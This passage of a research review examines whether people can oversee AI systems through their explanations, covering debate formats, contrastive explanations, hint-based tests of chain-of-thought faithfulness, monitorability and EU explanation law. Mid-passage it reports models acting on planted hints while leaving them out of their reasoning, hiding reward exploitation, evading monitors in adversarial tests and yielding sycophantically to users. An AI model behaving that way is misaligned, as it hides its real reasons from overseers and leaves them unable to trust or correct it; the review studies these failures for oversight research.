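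People who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 compared with 0.329), apparently because they were less sure of answers that were mostly right. Similarly, readers in Rahwan and colleagues' experiment did not fully regain their confidence in a conclusion after reading an answer to the objection. Lower confidence is a drawback when the original answer was right, and the operator cannot tell in advance whether it was.

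So far, debate is the only one of these two-sided formats that has increased the share of questions people answer correctly, compared with their first answers or with advice from a single adviser that is often wrong. Showing people separate arguments for both answers has made them agree with the system less often but has not reliably improved their overall accuracy. Evaluative AI has also reduced agreement, and it has slightly improved how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

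#### Weak objections and limited time

In a debate, one side always argues for the wrong answer. If the robot's battery were full, the system arguing for turning back would still get as much space as its opponent, and a capable language model could make its weak case sound plausible. After a debate, Rahman's mainstream judges changed about 13% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Evaluative AI can reduce this false balance by showing how strong each piece of evidence is. Le and colleagues describe a seven-step scale from "decisive-against" to "decisive-in-favor", which can keep a trivial objection from looking as strong as a decisive reason. This helps only if the software weights the evidence correctly, and a list of points for and against without these ratings would still look balanced.

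The formats also differ in how much time and effort they take. Each task in Rahman's study took about 11 minutes, which is a long time when a robot is in a tunnel and its battery may be low. Evaluative AI took no longer than recommendations in the house-price experiment, but *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* warns that it takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The extra effort seems easier to justify for a diagnosis than for frequent routine alerts.

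### Asking instead of telling

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested explanations phrased as questions. The 204 participants judged whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an ordinary explanation from an AI system that was always correct, and others got the relevant information as a question.

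People who got questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than either of the other groups, even though the ordinary explanations were always right and anyone who got them could have done well just by believing them. The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, also reports that questions made people want to check the information against other sources.

The result is about judging whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given. The tunnel operator gets this wrong if she infers from a faulty sensor that the battery is full. A question such as "Does that mean the battery has enough charge?" could help her notice the mistake, but she would not learn from it that the sensor is no longer faulty. The system in the experiment never made mistakes, so the study cannot show whether questions protect people from a system that does.

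Questions can also direct people to outside evidence. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each, they saw a language model's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the possible answers.

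The lists of questions did not help. People who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for people who did not. For every wrong answer the model gave, experts had judged that at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, but often fewer than half were. People may have missed the useful questions among the others. Doing research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

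The two studies used very different tasks, so they do not show that questions about logic always work better than questions about facts. But people can answer a question about logic from the text, while a factual question requires a search that may fail. If the robot asked, "Has anyone replaced this sensor since the fault was recorded?", the operator could find out with one phone call. That is much easier than the freelancers' task, so it is worth testing separately.

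### Explanations that anticipate the reader's choice

A system can also take the reader's view into account without arguing against itself, by giving a *contrastive* explanation, which answers the question "Why this rather than that?" For *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built software that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains only how the system's choice differs. The robot might tell the operator, "You may have expected the robot to turn back because of the low-battery warning. It is continuing because the sensor that gave the warning has a known fault."

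The software has four parts. One makes the recommendation, another predicts an average person's choice, and a third identifies where the two differ. A language model then puts the difference into words and adds some common knowledge. In the experiment, 628 people recommended exercise for others, either without AI or with one of four kinds of explanation:

- an ordinary explanation of the system's choice;
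- a contrast with the choice a person would probably make;
- a contrast with a randomly selected choice;
- a contrast with the participant's own choice, which they had made first.

People who saw contrasts with the predicted choice became significantly better at making these decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, but the two groups were about equally accurate when they had the system's help. It is less clear that the prediction itself mattered, because their advantage over people who saw a random contrast was only marginally significant.

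Asking people for their own choice first would avoid the need to predict it. Accuracy and learning were about the same as with prediction, but people felt less competent and less in control. The experiment measured only short-term learning, and it used one predicted average choice for everyone, which might not suit an experienced technician.

The operator could still assume from the robot's contrastive message that the battery is full, because the message addresses the action she might have chosen but not the conclusion she might draw from the explanation.

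### Reasoning with the system's arguments

In all these formats, the system supplies the material and the person judges it. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, want people to be able to change the arguments as well. They propose that a language model produce the arguments and the attacks between them, and that a separate program use formal rules to work out which arguments stand. Each argument would link to the text it came from. If a person added or removed an argument, the program would recalculate the result.

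For example, the operator could add argument E, that a technician replaced the sensor this morning. E attacks and defeats C, the claim that the sensor is faulty. B, the argument for turning back, then stands again and defeats A, so the robot turns back. The Aberdeen demonstrators did something similar, but the language model would remove the need for hand-written rules and typed symbols.

Separating the two jobs lets people check how the conclusion follows from the arguments, but it doesn't guarantee that the arguments are true or that the model interpreted the operator correctly. If the model recorded her remark as "a technician inspected the sensor" and found no conflict with C, the program would correctly calculate from that record that the robot should continue.

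Vasileiou and colleagues argue for future research and report no user test of their own. They cite prototypes that let people edit arguments, and a study showing that the format of medical explanations affects comprehension and trust. But they list the main practical questions as open: whether checking and correcting arguments takes longer than working alone, whether people and systems make fewer errors together, how easily people can find and fix a mistake, and whether the process reduces or adds to mental effort.

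## Can people check an autonomous system by reading its explanations?

The operator will know to tell the robot about the new sensor only if the robot's message shows that its decision depended on the old fault record. The message has to be true, and she has to read it correctly. Even then, updating the record helps only if the robot acts on the update. Researchers have mostly tested these requirements separately.

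| Requirement | In the robot's case | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The robot really did ignore the warning because of the fault record | Add something that changes the decision, and see whether the explanation mentions it |
| Recovery | The operator works out that the fault record removed the reason to turn back | Ask readers which parts of a text influenced which |
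| Prediction | She knows that the robot would turn back if the sensor worked | Ask readers what the system will do in a new case |
| Correction | She updates the record, and the robot turns back | Give readers a system that has made a mistake, and see whether they fix it |

### Does the explanation report the real reasons?

A language model keeps no list of its reasons that a researcher could compare with its explanation. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves:

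1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the model's stated reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is a simple ratio:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed

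If the model stays with B, the hint apparently had no effect and the case doesn't count. If it switches to C and supports that answer with several sentences of chemistry, the explanation omits the professor's hint, even though the chemistry may be excellent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023 they added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern. The biases changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

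Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out step-by-step working, or *reasoning text*, before they answer. People hoped to supervise these models by reading this text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

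The unfaithful texts were also longer than the faithful ones. This is a concern because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer.

Training that rewarded correct answers raised the faithfulness rates modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit the hints more often, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

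#### Twelve more models

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions from a broad academic test and a set of graduate-level science questions. His 41,832 runs correspond to asking each model every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs that included one.

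| Test | Model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did, so a buyer can't assume that a larger model will explain itself more faithfully. Small differences in the rate don't tell a buyer much either, because the rate also depends on how the reasoning is classified. Young had earlier classified the reasoning in the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For one kind of hint, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

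The models' openness also depended on the kind of hint. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the model's tendency to agree with people (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in a question's metadata or in code for grading the answers. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that found an even larger contrast. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high rate for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence of a high rate for another.

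People who read only a model's final answer may learn much less than those who also read its reasoning. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. The first figure may include texts that mention the hint only to dismiss it. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers summarise the reasoning and leave most of it out. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will usually not find out about the hint.

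#### What the hint test misses

A model could get a perfect score and still give unfaithful explanations, because the test covers one planted influence that is easy to put into words. It doesn't show whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate, or whether the model would report an influence that nobody thought to plant.

The test can also be unfair to a model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's answers and explanations can vary when it is asked the same question more than once. An answer that changes when the researcher adds a hint may therefore have changed by chance. Young reduced this problem with a setting that removes most of the randomness, but the number of runs implies that he asked each version of a question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that models' explanations of themselves are faithful, but also argues that existing tests aren't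 suited to measuring this.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with different reasoning for each. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter. Either explanation could look sensible to someone who saw only that one. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

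A designer can avoid much of the problem by having the system derive its answer from the explanation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, and a computer then runs the program to get the answer. The steps in the program produce the answer, much as the arguments in the Aberdeen demonstrators produced the route. But the translation can be wrong, and many questions can't sensibly be translated into a program.

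#### Watching for bad behaviour

*Monitorability* is how well someone can detect unwanted behaviour from what a model writes and does. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can still help people do this even when it is not a strictly faithful record of the model's reasoning. If a robot wrote in its reasoning text that it planned to ignore its operator, the operator could stop it without knowing whether the rest of the text was accurate.

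Text that shows no sign of trouble is harder to interpret, because the model may be well behaved or may have left the trouble out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, so a newer model can evidently behave more safely and yet be harder to check by reading. The company still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond examining reasoning text.

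### Can readers tell which reasons mattered?

Even if a reasoning text contains everything that influenced the answer, the reader still has to work out which parts had an effect. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether readers can do this, using reasoning texts for simple maths problems that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had solved correctly.

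They first had to establish which sentences in the reasoning text influenced later ones. They removed one sentence and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, they concluded that the missing sentence had influenced it. As in Young's test, they used a setting that kept the model from choosing words at random, so that only the missing sentence could cause a change.

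Participants then saw the text up to a highlighted sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change it. Only one was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also saw the start of the sentence the model wrote when the correct earlier sentence was removed.

One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The highlighted sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint is an obvious choice, but removing it had made no real difference, presumably because the model could still find the length in the original question.

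The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 such questions and got 29.0% right. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or technology didn't help, and neither did familiarity with reasoning texts or taking longer over a question.

Agreement among readers was also weak evidence that they were right. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 40% of those questions. If several of the tunnel operator's colleagues read the same reasoning text and agree about what it shows, they may all have made the same mistake.

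Readers were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B result is below chance, so something in that model's texts seems to have led readers to the wrong sentences. The cause could be the model's way of writing or the particular questions, since there were only about 25 for each model.

The sprint example also suggests a limit to what the experiment can show. Someone who chooses the sentence with the length in it has understood the arithmetic and knows why the answer is right. But the test requires readers to identify what caused the model to write a particular sentence next, which may depend on turns of phrase that have no bearing on the final answer. An operator doesn't necessarily need to know that, but she does need to know which facts the decision depended on. Levy and colleagues didn't test whether readers could identify those facts.

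Still, people who want to correct a system need to know where to intervene. If a reader had deleted the sentence stating the length from the reasoning text in the sprint problem, the model would have written the same thing again. People can do better with a short message that states a cause, as participants did in Robb and colleagues' study when they read why a simulated robot had failed. But a person designed those messages to be informative, whereas a model's training may reward reasoning text mainly for leading to the right answer.

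### Can readers predict what the system will do next?

A reader may not need to trace every influence if the explanation gives her a good enough idea of how the system behaves. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, measures how well explanations do this, using *counterfactual simulatability*. A counterfactual here is a new input, often a changed version of the original.

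The reader sees an input x, the model's output and its explanation, and forms an idea of how the model works, written h. For a new input x′, h(x′) is the output she expects. If she can't tell from what she has seen, h(x′) = ⊥, and the input counts as unsimulatable. The measure has two parts:

- **Generality** is how far the explanation lets her make predictions about other inputs.
- **Precision** is how often her predictions match what the model does.

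Suppose the operator reads the robot's usual message about the faulty sensor, then predicts what the robot will do in four other cases. The table compares her predictions with the behavior of two robots that send the same message. One ignores warnings from faulty sensors, as its message implies. The other never abandons an inspection with fewer than three sections left, and otherwise obeys every battery warning.

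| New case, with a low-battery warning unless stated | Operator's prediction | Robot that checks its sensors | Robot with the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor, one section left | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Working sensor, two sections left | Turns back | Turns back | Continues |
| Faulty sensor, five sections left | Continues | Continues | Turns back |
| A warning about an overheating motor | Can't tell | – | – |

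Her precision is three out of three for the first robot and one out of three for the second. The message is the same in both cases, so it is equally plausible. Testing people's predictions can reveal this difference in precision, but asking them to rate how convincing an explanation is can't.

The motor case doesn't count against the robot's precision, but it limits the generality of the message. However, participants in earlier experiments often gave definite answers to questions that an explanation did not settle, so an operator might well predict that the robot ignores motor warnings too. Her mistake would then count as low precision, even though the message had not misled her about anything it covered.

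#### Evidence that self-explanations help

Some recent work is more encouraging than the hint tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions. In its test, an observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a similar question. The test includes a version without the explanation because people can often guess what a model will do from its answer alone. The paper argues that models' explanations of their own answers improve these predictions.

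*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well people and language models could predict a model's behavior before and after they saw its explanation. The explanations improved both groups' predictions.

These results may be consistent with the hint tests. A model may usually answer a question for the reasons it gives and occasionally follow a hint without mentioning it. Its explanations would then help with most new questions and fail on the few where someone had planted an influence. Such explanations may be good enough for someone choosing a tutor or a search tool, but they offer much less protection against a system that follows an unwanted influence only in rare but important cases.

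A reader can also predict a system's decisions correctly when the stated reason is false. Suppose a bank refuses loans to people from certain neighbourhoods and tells them that their incomes are too low. Most incomes there are low, so a reader who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. But she will wrongly expect the bank to lend to high earners from those neighbourhoods, who have the best grounds for complaint.

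The choice of new cases therefore affects the result. If researchers test readers on other real applicants, the bank's false explanation will help them predict most decisions correctly. If researchers take one refused applicant and raise only his income, readers will predict that he now gets the loan, but the bank will refuse him again. Changing one feature at a time is a stricter test of the stated reason, though it may measure less well how accurately readers would predict the bank's usual decisions.

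An explanation can also be true but useless for prediction. The hypothetical bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's income can truthfully report that it used income, but nobody could predict its next decision from that. Prediction is probably the most useful of these tests for an operator, who has to decide when to leave the robot alone, but it can't replace a test of whether the reasons are real.

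### Can readers correct the system?

Correction is the most demanding task for the reader. The tunnel operator has to notice that the message depends on the fault record, realise that the record is out of date, enter the new fact and check that the robot responds sensibly.

Many experiments on explanations test only whether people find errors. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study could reject a path that went through a wall, and those in Si and colleagues' study could reject a false claim about Joe Torre. Neither group repaired the system, so the next person to ask about Torre would have received the same false claim. The Aberdeen demonstrators did let users repair the system, but their papers report no test of how well users did so, and Vasileiou and colleagues still list this as an open question.

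Language models make it easier to try to correct a system, but harder to judge the result. The operator could type "a technician replaced that sensor this morning", and the model might reply that the robot should turn back. But Young cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. The model may have changed its advice because she seemed to disagree, and it might have done the same if she had been wrong.

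An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the correction. Some participants would tell the system that the technician had replaced the sensor, and others that he had repainted its cover. A system that uses its stated reasons should turn back only in the first case. If it turns back in both, the participants have overruled it without correcting its reasoning. The experiment should also include false corrections, because a system that accepts every correction can be led into error by any user who is mistaken.

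A model can also state what would change its answer, and researchers can check whether it is right. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models produce such changes and measures three things:

- **faithfulness**, whether the model's own prediction changes when it receives the edited text;
- **minimality**, how close the edited text stays to the original;
- **human alignment**, how far the edit overlaps with the evidence that people had marked as relevant.

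Suppose the robot's software reports that it would have turned back if the sensor had been working. The operator or an engineer can test this claim by rerunning the software with input from a working sensor and checking whether it turns the robot back. They don't have to trust the model's account of its own reasoning.

But a change can pass this test without revealing the original reason. Telling the robot that the tunnel is on fire would probably also make it turn back. Minimality helps exclude such cases, since a small edit is less likely to introduce a new reason. Human alignment has a different use. If the edit changes the decision but involves something no expert considers relevant, the model may be relying on evidence it should ignore.

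Even an accurate statement of this kind shows the operator only that the state of the sensor matters. She or a colleague still has to know that the sensor is new. Software that listed the date of each fact might help her more than a better explanation, because an entry from last spring would give her a reason to ask whether it was still true.

### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them. An applicant for a loan might have this right, but the tunnel operator wouldn't have it merely because she supervises the robot.

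*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-203/22, arose after a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK. The company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

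A second Austrian court then appointed an expert to help it decide what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included the data about CK, the formula, the value the agency had given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK verify this information, the expert added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK could not check even a complete explanation just by reading it, because she also needed other cases to compare it with.

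The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain an automated credit assessment to the person assessed. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can see which of their data it used and how, and can understand and challenge the decision. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

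The words "actually applied" mean that the duty requires a faithful explanation. A plausible account that a language model wrote after the decision would satisfy it only if the account was also true. The digit-adding bank would presumably also fail if it told applicants only that it had used their income, and not how.

The Court also suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. Earlier experiments found that readers often assume the features in a counterfactual mattered most to the original decision. CK could therefore receive an accurate counterfactual and still challenge the wrong part of the decision.

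#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. It applies if all of these conditions hold:

- the organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted;
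- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way;
- she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already gives her the same right.

The GDPR's rules focus on decisions based solely on automated processing. As worded, Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output, such as a loan officer's decision to reject an applicant because of a score. This matters because experiments on overreliance suggest that such a person may accept the system's mistakes along with its explanation.

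The right in Article 86 is formally in force, but people may find it hard to use before the end of 2027. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 113, which lists the exceptions, does not postpone Article 86. But the right covers only decisions that involve high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk, along with the main duties for them, until 2 December 2027. This reading is inferred from how the provisions fit together, and a court could disagree.

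Under the Omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Organisations whose systems are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that installed its scoring software in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

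#### Do people have to understand correctly?

The Court requires an explanation that enables a person to understand, and Article 86 requires one that is clear and meaningful. Neither requires an organisation to test whether recipients understand the explanation or what else they infer from it. A lawyer could reasonably argue that an explanation most readers misunderstand fails the Court's standard, and reader tests would be good evidence for this. But the applicant would have to raise the point, and she would have no reason to do so if she had confidently misread her letter.

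*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a related objection from Edwards and Veale (2017). They argued that even an accurate account of which factors led to a decision is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object to the decision. By that standard, a company would have to consider what readers can do with an explanation as well as whether each sentence is true.

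*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that explanation methods come with cards stating their limitations, and suggests that the cards could help organisations meet the AI Act's transparency requirements. The cards resemble the statements of scope that reduced misreadings in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, but in that experiment a chatbot explained the limits in reply to people's own questions. An applicant who receives a card with her refusal would have to read it and then apply its general warning to the conclusion she has already drawn.
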